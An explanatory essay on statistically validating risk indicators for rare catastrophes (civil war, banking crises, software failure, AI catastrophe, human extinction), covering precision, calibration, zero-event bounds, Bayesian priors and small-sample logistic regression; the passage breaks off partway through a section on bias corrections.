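# Validating risk indicators for rare catastrophic events

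## What a risk indicator claims and how it can be checked

A risk indicator is a measurable sign, or a score combining several signs, that its users treat as evidence that a specified harmful event is more likely. Central banks track how far a country's credit has risen above its long-run trend as a sign of a coming banking crisis. Doctors combine age, blood pressure and cholesterol into a score for heart disease risk. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test each new system for hacking skill or biological knowledge and treat a high score as a sign of danger. Validating an indicator means finding out whether it is related to the event in the way its users suppose. This is routine when the event happens thousands of times a year, but much harder when the event is a catastrophe that has happened only a few times or never.

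People make four different claims about risk indicators, often without separating them. Take a civil war risk score. Its developers may claim that it ranks countries correctly, so that those with high scores fall into war more often than those with low scores. They may claim that its probabilities are right, so that war follows about 5% of the time when the score gives a 5% chance. They may claim that it gives warning in time for someone to act. Or they may claim that it measures a cause of war, so that a government would change the chance of war by changing what the score measures.

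One of these claims can be true without the others being true. A score can rank every country correctly even when its probabilities are twice as high as they should be. If a forecaster gives every country the same long-run average probability, the forecasts will be roughly correct overall but won't show which countries are at greater risk.

### A worked example

Suppose that records cover 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), and that civil war broke out in 10 of them. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is then 1%. A hypothetical indicator raised an alarm before 8 of the 10 wars and in 99 of the 990 peaceful country-years. Its sensitivity, the share of events it flagged beforehand, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-events it flagged, is 10%. Its specificity, the share of non-events it did not flag, is 90%.

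| | War followed | No war followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No alarm | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Most of the indicator's alarms are false, which will probably surprise someone who hears that it catches 80% of wars and errs on only 10% of peaceful years. War followed 8 of 107 alarms, or about 7.5%, a share known as the indicator's precision. Precision is low because peaceful years outnumber wars by 99 to 1, so even a 10% error rate produces far more false alarms than there are wars to catch. The alarm is still informative, since without one the chance of war was about 0.2%. Whether 7.5% justifies action depends on what the action costs. Even a measure that always prevented the war would pay for itself only if a war cost more than about 13 times as much as the measure. Jordà, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argues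 more generally that the success of financial crisis forecasts depends more on the economic consequences of acting on them than on the usual measures of accuracy.

Plain accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out correct, is a poor measure for rare events. The indicator was right in 899 cases of 1,000, or 89.9%. A forecaster who always said "no war" would have been right 99% of the time and would have missed every war. The same problem arose in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts that were 96.6% correct. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have scored 98.2%. Finley had still shown some skill, because he forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes with 72 false alarms. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed measuring this skill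 as the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, which gives Finley 0.52 and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado zero.

The invented indicator has a further weakness, which matters more for catastrophes than any of the above. Its 80% sensitivity is estimated from only ten wars. An exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true sensitivities under which a result like 8 out of 10 would not be too surprising, runs from about 44% to 97%. Precision would be about 4% at the bottom of that range and about 9% at the top. The false-alarm rate is estimated from 990 cases, so its interval is only about 8% to 12%. Adding more peaceful years to the data would not narrow the range for sensitivity.

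### Reading a coefficient

Many indicators come out of logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to one or more predictors. It works with odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, and it assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum:

log(odds) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a predictor and each b is its coefficient, which the method estimates from the data. A one-unit rise in a predictor, with the others held fixed, adds b to the log-odds and so multiplies the odds by e^b, which is called the odds ratio. A coefficient of 0 gives an odds ratio of 1, meaning no association. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, and a negative coefficient lowers them. In the civil war example, the odds are 8 to 99 after an alarm and 2 to 891 without one, so the odds ratio is 36 and the coefficient is about 3.6.

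A high odds ratio is easy to mistake for a high probability that an alarm is right. An alarm with an odds ratio of 36 can be wrong more than nine times in ten. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, correctly computes an odds ratio of about 45 for Finley's forecasts but then interprets it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. Those odds were 28 to 72. The odds ratio is those odds divided by the far smaller odds of a tornado when Finley had forecast none.

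### Ranking and probability

Most scores take many values, and the user picks the threshold at which a score becomes an alarm. A lower threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn event case scores higher than a randomly drawn non-event case, with ties counting half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect one has 1, and the all-or-nothing alarm in the example has 0.85.

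The AUROC does not depend on how common the event is, so it is convenient for comparing indicators but does not measure precision. If civil wars were ten times rarer and the indicator worked as before, its AUROC would still be 0.85, but fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

A good AUROC also doesn't show that the stated probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies later observed. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The two ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk, so under the usual rule of treating anyone above 20%, it would have selected 206 of every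 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

Checking calibration takes many events. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without to draw a curve of stated against observed risk. At a base rate of 1% per country-year, it would take 20,000 country-years to observe 200 civil wars, or about a century of data at the present number of states. A weaker test compares only the average stated probability with the overall event rate, but it is also imprecise when events are few: 10 wars in 1,000 country-years are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. For rare catastrophes, then, there may be some data to support a claim that an indicator ranks cases correctly, but almost none to show that its probabilities are right.

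### Warning in time

An indicator that peaks on the day of the disaster may rank cases very well but leaves no time to act. Drehmann and Juselius (2012) work out what timing a bank regulator needs from early warning indicators (EWIs) in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*. The signal should come at least one and a half to two years ahead, because data arrive late, officials hesitate, and banks get a year to comply with a higher capital requirement. It should not come more than about five years ahead, because political resistance to intervention grows while a boom goes on. They therefore compute the AUROC separately for each lead time, using 25 crises in 27 economies.

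Which indicator performs best depends on the lead time. In the published version, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), the credit-to-GDP gap (credit relative to national output, measured against its long-run trend) performs best at longer horizons, and the debt service ratio (the share of income spent on interest and repayments) at shorter ones. In the draft, the debt service ratio is strongest in the last four quarters before a crisis, which is too late for a regulator to start acting by the paper's own standard. An AUROC pooled across all lead times would hide these differences.

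The length of the window also affects the score. *What do EWIs tell us?*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), counts a crisis as correctly predicted if the indicator crossed its threshold at least once in the preceding 12 quarters. A longer window would raise the sensitivity without any change in the indicator. The BIS also sets its thresholds to catch at least two thirds of past crises at the "red" level and at least 90% at the "amber" level. Because analysts chose these thresholds to fit past data, the indicator may catch a different share of future crises.

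### Fitting the past and predicting the future

A model with enough adjustable parts can match any record, including its noise, which statisticians call overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues explain that an overfitted model ranks cases less well on new data and gives probabilities that are too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones. They add that with small datasets it can be reasonable not to build a model at all. Because of overfitting, a good fit to the cases used to build an indicator is weak evidence for it. A backtest provides stronger evidence by fitting the model to earlier data and scoring its forecasts on later history that is already known. A live forecast, published before the outcome, is stronger still because the forecaster cannot adjust the model to fit what happened.

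A risk score that works on new cases from one population may not work as well in another. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* reports that a fall-risk score had an AUROC of 0.825 among the older people it was developed for, 0.777 among working-age mental health patients, and 0.696 among people with learning disabilities. Recalibration, which rescales the probabilities, cannot correct this kind of drop when the predictors relate differently to the outcome in the new population.

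### Signs and causes

Predicting an event and explaining it are different aims. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observes that many disciplines use statistical models almost only for causal explanation and assume that a model that explains well will also predict well. With risk indicators, it is also tempting to make the opposite mistake and assume that a good predictor is a cause. For example, the withdrawal of embassy staff may be an excellent predictor of war, but ordering the staff to stay would not prevent war.

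Supporting a causal claim requires changing the thing measured and comparing the results, finding a natural event that made the same change, or defending a detailed account of the mechanism. Forecasting records alone are not enough, and they become harder to interpret when people act on the indicator. If a government heeds an alarm and prevents a war, the alarm will look false in the records.

### Which evidence answers which question

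A large enough test on new cases can show whether an indicator's ranking, calibration and timing are all accurate, provided that events are common. Evaluators of rare-event indicators have to rely on separate kinds of evidence, each of which covers less than such a test would.

| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Probability theory | How high could the true rate be, given few events or none? |
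| Resampling and simulation (refitting a model on altered or artificial data) | Do the coefficients depend on a handful of cases? |
| Comparison of rival models | Do equally reasonable models flag the same cases? |
| Backtests and live forecasts | Does the indicator rank cases and give warning outside the data that shaped it? |
| Individual cases | Did the event come about by the route that the model assumes? |
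| Near misses (occurrences that went part of the way to a catastrophe before something stopped them) | How often do the early steps happen, and what halts them? |
| Experiments | Does a change in the thing measured change the harm that people can do? |
| Risk models and expert forecasts | What probability follows from stated assumptions, and how good is the forecasters' record? |

### Why AI catastrophe is the hardest case

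In AI risk management, risk indicators are usually called key risk indicators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines a key risk indicator as a quantifiable measurement of an AI system's behaviour that can serve as indirect evidence for a quantity in a risk model, such as the chance that a criminal group with access to the system could develop a certain type of malware. Most such indicators are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which evaluators score many systems. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that once an indicator reaches its threshold, the developer must raise its safeguards to a matching level or pause development.

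A rule like that depends on at least two of the four claims: that systems with higher scores are more dangerous, and that a system will cross the threshold before it does serious harm. It seldom includes a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers' thresholds mostly use capability as a proxy for risk and do not state the likelihood and severity of harm. Murray and colleagues call capabilities only the source of risk, since harm also depends on the attacker, the target and the attack path.

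Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their account of a workshop with 22 experts. AI risk models cannot be checked this way, because the catastrophes they describe have not occurred and nobody has documented the near misses well. They write that a model cannot be shown to be valid if it has never been tested against outcomes, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat its purpose.

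Nuclear war poses a similar problem. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky argued that prediction is impossible for a single event that either happens or does not. He contrasted this with terrorist attacks, where his group had data on more than 50,000 events in some 12,000 cities. "Impossible" is too strong, since even a record of years without a nuclear war is evidence against the highest annual rates. But the contrast is sound, because his group's methods work by drawing on many similar cases, and a first catastrophe has none.

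Risk indicators for AI are also harder to validate because the systems keep changing. An old score may rank new systems less well, just as a medical risk score may rank patients less well in a new population. Murray and colleagues note that results from uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system raises people's success at a task, apply to one system and soon go out of date. Benchmarks stay useful for longer, but they no longer separate the best systems once those systems all score near the maximum.

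Partial checks remain possible. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of uplift studies with a risk model's estimates for the same step, such as how much AI help improves a novice hacker's results. They also warn against using one model for every purpose, because deciding whether a system has crossed a danger threshold requires clarity near the threshold, while choosing among safeguards requires an accurate picture of causes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating an AI system's risk continuously from its behaviour, similarly uses separate scores for predicting observable behaviour, estimating hidden risk and intervening successfully. A method that perfectly predicts what a system will do next therefore gets no credit, on that basis alone, for estimating how dangerous the system is.

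## What few events, or none, can show in theory

If a catastrophe has never happened, a short calculation shows how high an annual probability must be for the record to rule it out.

### The bound from zero events

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening every year, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of one quiet year is 1 − p, and the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made the quiet run less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the solution of

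(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n years without an event, the 95% upper limit on the annual probability is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eighty event-free years, about the length of the record for nuclear war, give an upper limit of about 3.7%. Four event-free years, about the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT, give an upper limit of about 53% for an AI catastrophe.

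Neither figure is an estimate of the risk. We would also expect eighty quiet years if the annual probability were one in a million. The cap also does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below it, because that chance depends on how plausible the various rates were to begin with.

A single event would still leave the annual probability very uncertain. With one event in 80 years, the 95% lower and upper limits are about 0.06% and 5.8%, a factor of 90 apart. In a long record with ten events, the limits differ by a factor of about 3.

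Validating a risk indicator is harder still, because the indicator splits the record. Suppose that an indicator of nuclear war stood at "high" in 10 of the 80 years. Those 10 years cap the annual probability at about 26% when the indicator is high, and the other 70 cap it at about 4.2% when the indicator is low. The record is therefore consistent with the high years having been far more dangerous than the low ones or no more dangerous at all.

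### When the rate changes

The bound assumes a constant rate. If the probability varies from year to year, a period without events limits only the total risk over that period, however it was spread across the years.

Suppose the hazard, the rate at which the event tends to occur, doubles every year. About half of the total hazard then falls in the latest year. Four years without an event would cap the probability of an event in the fourth year at about 80%. Eighty such years would cap it at about 78% for the eightieth year, compared with 3.7% under a constant hazard. Waiting longer barely lowers the cap because the early years had almost no risk and so provide almost no information about the present.

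Nobody has shown that the risk from AI doubles every year, but developers replace their systems every few months. A record without catastrophes on old systems is evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two are similar. Barrett, a participant at the National Academies workshop, said of rare events in general that analysts have to repeat their calculations as the underlying estimates change, because systems keep evolving.

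The bound also assumes that years are independent, which is false when quiet years cluster. If a stable balance of power prevents war for twenty years, those years are closer to one observation than to twenty.

### Telling two forecasters apart

It also takes many years of outcomes to tell which of two forecasters is right. Suppose a pessimist puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is then 0.99 for the pessimist and 0.999 for the optimist, so each such year multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After 80 years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the optimist by only about 2 to 1, and it takes about 331 such years to reach 20 to 1.

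If a pessimist puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%, a catastrophe would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1, enough to offset about 254 quiet years. Smaller probabilities take longer to tell apart. About 31 quiet years would favour a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by 20 to 1, but it would take more than 3,300 to favour 0.01% over 0.1% as strongly. Two experts who disagree tenfold about a very unlikely catastrophe will therefore probably never learn from events which of them was closer.

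### Pooling many cases

Watching many countries or systems at once provides evidence faster, but the resulting cap applies only to the group's average rate, and one country could be far more dangerous than the rest. If fifty countries go twenty years without the event, that makes 1,000 country-years, and the cap is about 0.3% per country-year. Data from fifty independent countries would also distinguish the pessimist's estimate from the optimist's in under seven years.

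Orlitsky's work on terrorist attacks, which he described at the National Academies workshop, relies on pooling of this kind. He and his students used a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It divides the number of places that have had exactly one event by the total number of events to estimate the share of future events that will occur in places with none so far. If 1,000 attacks have occurred and 60 cities have had exactly one, about 6% of the next attacks should occur in cities with no earlier attack. Orlitsky reported that the predictions matched the actual numbers well. For a global catastrophe that has never happened, both numbers are zero, so the formula gives no estimate.

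David Aldous, a member of the workshop's planning committee, objected that such methods treat the data as if they had no structure, although the cities where attacks occur do have one. Structure matters for the zero-event bound too, because cases that share causes add less information than their number suggests. A standard rough guide is that m cases with a correlation of r between each pair are worth about

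m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Take a war with a 1% annual chance in each of 50 countries and a correlation of 0.1, which means that a war in one country raises the chance in each of the others to about 11% that year. The 50 countries are then worth about 8.5 independent ones. Twenty quiet years cap the rate at roughly 1.8%, not 0.3%. However many countries an analyst adds, they will never be worth more than 10.

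Pooling also requires a judgement about which cases belong together. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a company whose development method has produced a safe product n times out of n. If nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next product will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes this is 6/7, so the next product has a 1 in 7 chance of being unsafe. They argue that even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The same difficulty arises in inferring that the next AI system will be safe because the last five were.

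### The limits of testing

Testers can run many trials of a system before its release, but aviation engineers found that they still could not run nearly enough to demonstrate the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours by the zero-event bound, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one copy of the system.

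In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA examined a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years, and testing more than ten is rarely affordable.

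Butler and Finelli find an exception. If a system receives only one input a day in normal use, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes about 1.3 years. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that rate is no faster than real use. AI developers can run many tests faster than real use, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that test cases must also be statistically representative of the inputs the system will meet in operation, which is not always easy to arrange.

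Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued exactly, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that remain late in testing are the ones that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

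A fix can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it may be than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to regain confidence after a fix seems to be another long run without failure. Retraining an AI system to remove a dangerous behaviour presumably raises the same problem.

Engineers have also tried redundancy. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that this estimate depends on the failures being independent. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

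The versions often fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams work separately, because some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every version fail.

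Testing may not reveal that a system's versions fail together more often than they would if they were independent. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers could watch for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. They would then estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 10 billion per hour, more than 300 times too low. Experiments can therefore disprove independence but cannot confirm it at very low failure rates. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards also assumes independence.

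Testing can still support more modest reliability claims. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software. They cite a British guideline that nuclear plants should never assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, and a test of that length is often feasible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The two positions are compatible because the 1993 arguments apply to extremely low failure rates. Analysts can also extrapolate from smaller accidents or from an AI system's rarest outputs, but they must then also assume how these relate to the catastrophe.

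### What a prior has to supply

The zero-event bound uses nothing except the record. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the record came in, and updates it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it yields a direct probability of future failure. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as

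((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe the prior. Very roughly, the prior carries the same weight as having already seen a failures in b hours.

For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the formula reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 quiet hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. The observer can give even odds on a billion more quiet hours only after seeing a billion.

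A strong prior changes the answer, but the answer then comes almost entirely from the prior. With a = 1 and b = 1 million, the observer starts with even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failure. A successful test of 1,000 hours raises that figure only to 1,001,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong priors can be legitimate but insist that they need a scientific foundation.

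Few people can honestly specify a whole prior curve. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method from software reliability research, requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 50% confident that the annual risk is at most 0.1%". The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. The result is the lowest confidence that anyone who holds the belief could have after seeing the record.

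Suppose that the claim to support is that the annual risk is at most 1%, and call the assessor's initial confidence in the 0.1% figure θ. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly 0.1%, where a quiet record is least likely within the range that the assessor specified. It puts the rest just above 1%, where the claim is false but a quiet record is as likely as it can be. After n quiet years, the confidence that the risk is at most 1% is at least

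θ × 0.999^n / (θ × 0.999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.99^n).

This worst case is the dispute between the optimist and the pessimist again, with θ as the initial confidence in the optimist.

| Initial confidence that the risk is at most 0.1% | After 4 quiet years, confidence that it is at most 1% | After 80 | After 331 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 69% |
| 50% | 51% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

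The method's main advantage is that critics can see exactly which belief to challenge. Over short records, the final confidence is almost the same as the initial one. The method is conservative only about what the assessor did not specify, so an overconfident θ gives an overconfident answer. This form of the method also still assumes a constant rate and independent years.

The initial confidence must come from evidence other than the years without an event, or the assessor will count those years twice. Littlewood and Strigini review several possible sources, including the record of similar products and mathematical proofs about the design. They conclude that each source supports only modest claims and that combining them helps only a little. For AI catastrophe, the initial confidence would have to come largely from risk models and expert judgement, which also need validating.

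### Events that would leave no observers

All of these calculations use survival as evidence that the risk is low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, argue that this is a mistake for catastrophes that could kill everyone able to examine the record. People can't find a past human extinction in the historical data, because no one would have survived to look for it. They conclude that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate such risks. If they are right, the zero-event bound is no evidence that the risk of human extinction is low.

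Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reconstructs their main example as a supervolcano that erupts with probability 1/2 in each period and kills everyone in 9 eruptions out of 10. People survive a period if there is no eruption (probability 0.5) or if there is one and it doesn't kill them (0.05). Among the periods people survive, the share with an eruption is therefore 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. People who survive for a long time will find an eruption in about 1 period in 11, which understates the true rate of 1 in 2 by a factor of 5.5.

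Thomas, a philosopher, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimate by 5.5. Survivors know both how many eruptions there were and that they survived. Given survival, the eruption count points to a higher true rate than the observed one. But survival is itself evidence for a low rate, and he shows that the two effects cancel out. Leaving out the evidence from survival is a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

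A small example can test both arguments. It has a million planets where the eruption rate is 1/2 per period and a million where it is 1/11. On both kinds of planet, nine in ten eruptions are fatal. After 11 periods, the inhabitants of one planet look back and find exactly one eruption.

| | Eruption rate 1/2 | Eruption rate 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets with survivors after 11 periods | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
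| Of these, planets with exactly one eruption | about 540 | about 38,600 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors on the dangerous planets see misleadingly few eruptions. Among planets with survivors, exactly one eruption is about four times as common on the dangerous ones (39%) as on the safer ones (10%). But survival is about 280 times as common on the safer planets. Together, this evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1, so the inhabitants should conclude that the true rate is probably close to the observed one.

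Thomas also answers the worry that people could not have observed their own extinction. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's record from a safe distance and could have observed a human extinction. The Martian and the human have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same conclusion. The evidence carries the same weight even though the human could not have observed an extinction.

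This is persuasive, but it does not settle every question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose there are so many planets that some survivors are certain to exist whichever eruption rate is true, and that they treat themselves as a random draw from only those observers alive after 11 periods. They would then ignore the 280 to 1 and keep the 4 to 1, and the anthropic shadow would return. But that comparison group is hard to justify, and using it would also mean that someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has learned nothing about whether the gun was likely to fire. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the principles involved.

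In practice, the dispute can matter less than it first appears. Thomas discusses work by Tegmark and Bostrom on vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy every planet in its region of space. Using a method they devised to avoid the anthropic shadow, they found, at 95% confidence, that such events happen on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas applies the zero-event bound directly to the 13.7 billion years without such an event and gets a limit of once in 4.5 billion years.

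The dispute matters more for estimates of human extinction. Thomas takes the human species to be 200,000 years old, which caps the annual probability of extinction at about 1 in 67,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, whose 2019 estimate he examines, worried that a species might need a long history before it could study its own past, in which case our survival so far could be very weak evidence of a low extinction rate. Thomas replies that the long history is still evidence of a low rate, and the small example supports him. The cap covers only hazards that were present throughout at a roughly steady rate, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so it excludes those from technologies invented in the last century.

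## Detecting unstable coefficients by resampling and simulation

The calculations so far used only the number of events. Most risk indicators also rely on the claim that the events had something in common beforehand, and analysts usually express that claim as a coefficient in a logistic regression. They can estimate the coefficient once a catastrophe has happened a few times, but one or two events may determine most of its size.

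### One table worked by hand

Suppose an analyst has records of 10 events and 100 non-events. A warning sign was present before 8 of the events and in 20 of the non-events.

| | Sign present | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 8 | 2 |
| No event | 20 | 80 |

The odds of an event are 8 to 20 with the sign and 2 to 80 without it, so the odds ratio is (8 × 80) / (2 × 20) = 16. To get a confidence interval, the analyst takes the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 2.77. Its standard error is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four cells:

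√(1/8 + 1/2 + 1/20 + 1/80) = 0.83.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 3 to 81.

The two events without the sign account for most of that width, because they contribute 1/2 to a sum of about 0.69. With 1,000 non-events instead of 100, in the same proportions, the interval would still run from about 3 to 76.

Suppose a historian re-examines one of those two events and decides that the sign was there after all. The odds ratio rises to 36. If she decides the same about the other event, the odds ratio becomes infinite, because every event now has the sign. Statisticians call this separation. Chang (2026) explains in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that under separation the fit keeps improving as the coefficient grows, so no finite value is best.

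The odds ratio is infinite because none of the 80 records without the sign had an event. By the zero-event bound, the chance of an event in such records could still be as high as 3.7%, so the infinite ratio doesn't show that the event cannot happen without the sign.

A traditional fix is to add 0.5 to every cell. In the separated table, this gives an odds ratio of (10.5 × 80.5) / (0.5 × 20.5), or about 82.

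| Events that showed the sign | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adding 0.5 to each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 8 of 10 | 16 | 13 |
| 9 of 10 | 36 | 25 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 82 |

The repaired estimates are all finite, but they still change about tenfold when three events change. The last estimate also depends heavily on the constant added to each cell of the separated table. A constant of 0.1 would give about 400.

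### Events per variable

Most models have several predictors, whose coefficients are all estimated from the same few events. The number of events per variable is the number of events divided by the number of estimated coefficients. In the 1990s, medical statisticians adopted the rule that it should be at least ten. By that rule, a model fitted to ten wars can have only one predictor.

Chang measured how often ordinary logistic regression breaks down when events are scarce, using simulated data and the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a large American study in which 302 of 20,190 records show poor health. Each figure below comes from 1,000 samples. Chang counts a fit as unstable if the sample contains only one kind of outcome, the fitting procedure does not converge, or the results are numerically extreme.

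| Data | Predictors | Average events | Events per variable | Unstable fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Simulated | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 2% |
| Simulated | 20 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Simulated | 50 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 100% |
| RAND | 6 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
| RAND | 6 | 14.9 | 2.5 | 3.5% |
| RAND | 27 | 15.1 | 0.6 | 99.6% |

The 27 predictors in the last row are the same six variables with their squares and products added, a routine step that made nearly every fit fail. But the table doesn't support a threshold of ten events per variable, because breakdowns were already uncommon at about three. It also doesn't show that the other fits were good, because a coefficient can be three times too large without meeting any of Chang's criteria for a breakdown.

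Critics of the rule of ten object that the ratio of events to variables leaves out too much. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem with simulations in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*. They fitted models with ten predictors and computed the calibration slope, roughly the factor by which a model's effects must be multiplied to fit new data. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. At five events per variable, ordinary regression had an average slope of 0.87 when the predictors were strong and 0.61 when they were half as strong. At 15 events per variable, well above the rule's minimum of ten, the slopes were 0.97 and 0.86.

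Van Smeden and colleagues added in 2016 that earlier simulations had produced conflicting results about the rule partly because researchers had handled separated samples differently. Analysts can also appear to satisfy the rule by trying thirty variables, keeping three and counting only those three.

Riley and colleagues published replacement formulas in 2019. Their main one gives the number of records needed to hold overfitting to a chosen level:

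n = m / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here m is the number of candidate coefficients, including any that the analyst later drops, and S is the target calibration slope, usually 0.9. R² is the Cox–Snell measure of how much the predictors explain, and the analyst has to guess its value in advance.

For civil war at a base rate of 1% per country-year, the highest possible R² is about 0.106. If a model with five candidate coefficients achieves 15% of that maximum, the formula requires about 2,800 country-years, with 28 wars. If it achieves only 5%, the formula requires about 8,500 country-years, with 85 wars. The model therefore needs about 6 or 17 events per variable, depending on how informative its predictors are.

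Another of the formulas sets the number of records needed to estimate the overall event rate φ to within a margin δ:

n = (1.96/δ)² × φ(1 − φ)

A margin of error of five percentage points is common in medicine, but at a 1% base rate, only 16 records are needed to meet it. A more useful margin of 0.2 points would require about 9,500 records. Anyone applying these formulas to rare events has to choose smaller margins.

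### Corrections for few events

Ordinary logistic regression uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. With few events, these estimates are also biased. King and Zeng, two political scientists, proposed a correction in 2001 that many conflict researchers use. The simplest case is a model with no predictors, which estimates only the log-odds of the event from n records. If the true probability is p, the estimate is off on average by about

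(p − ½) / (np(1 − p)).

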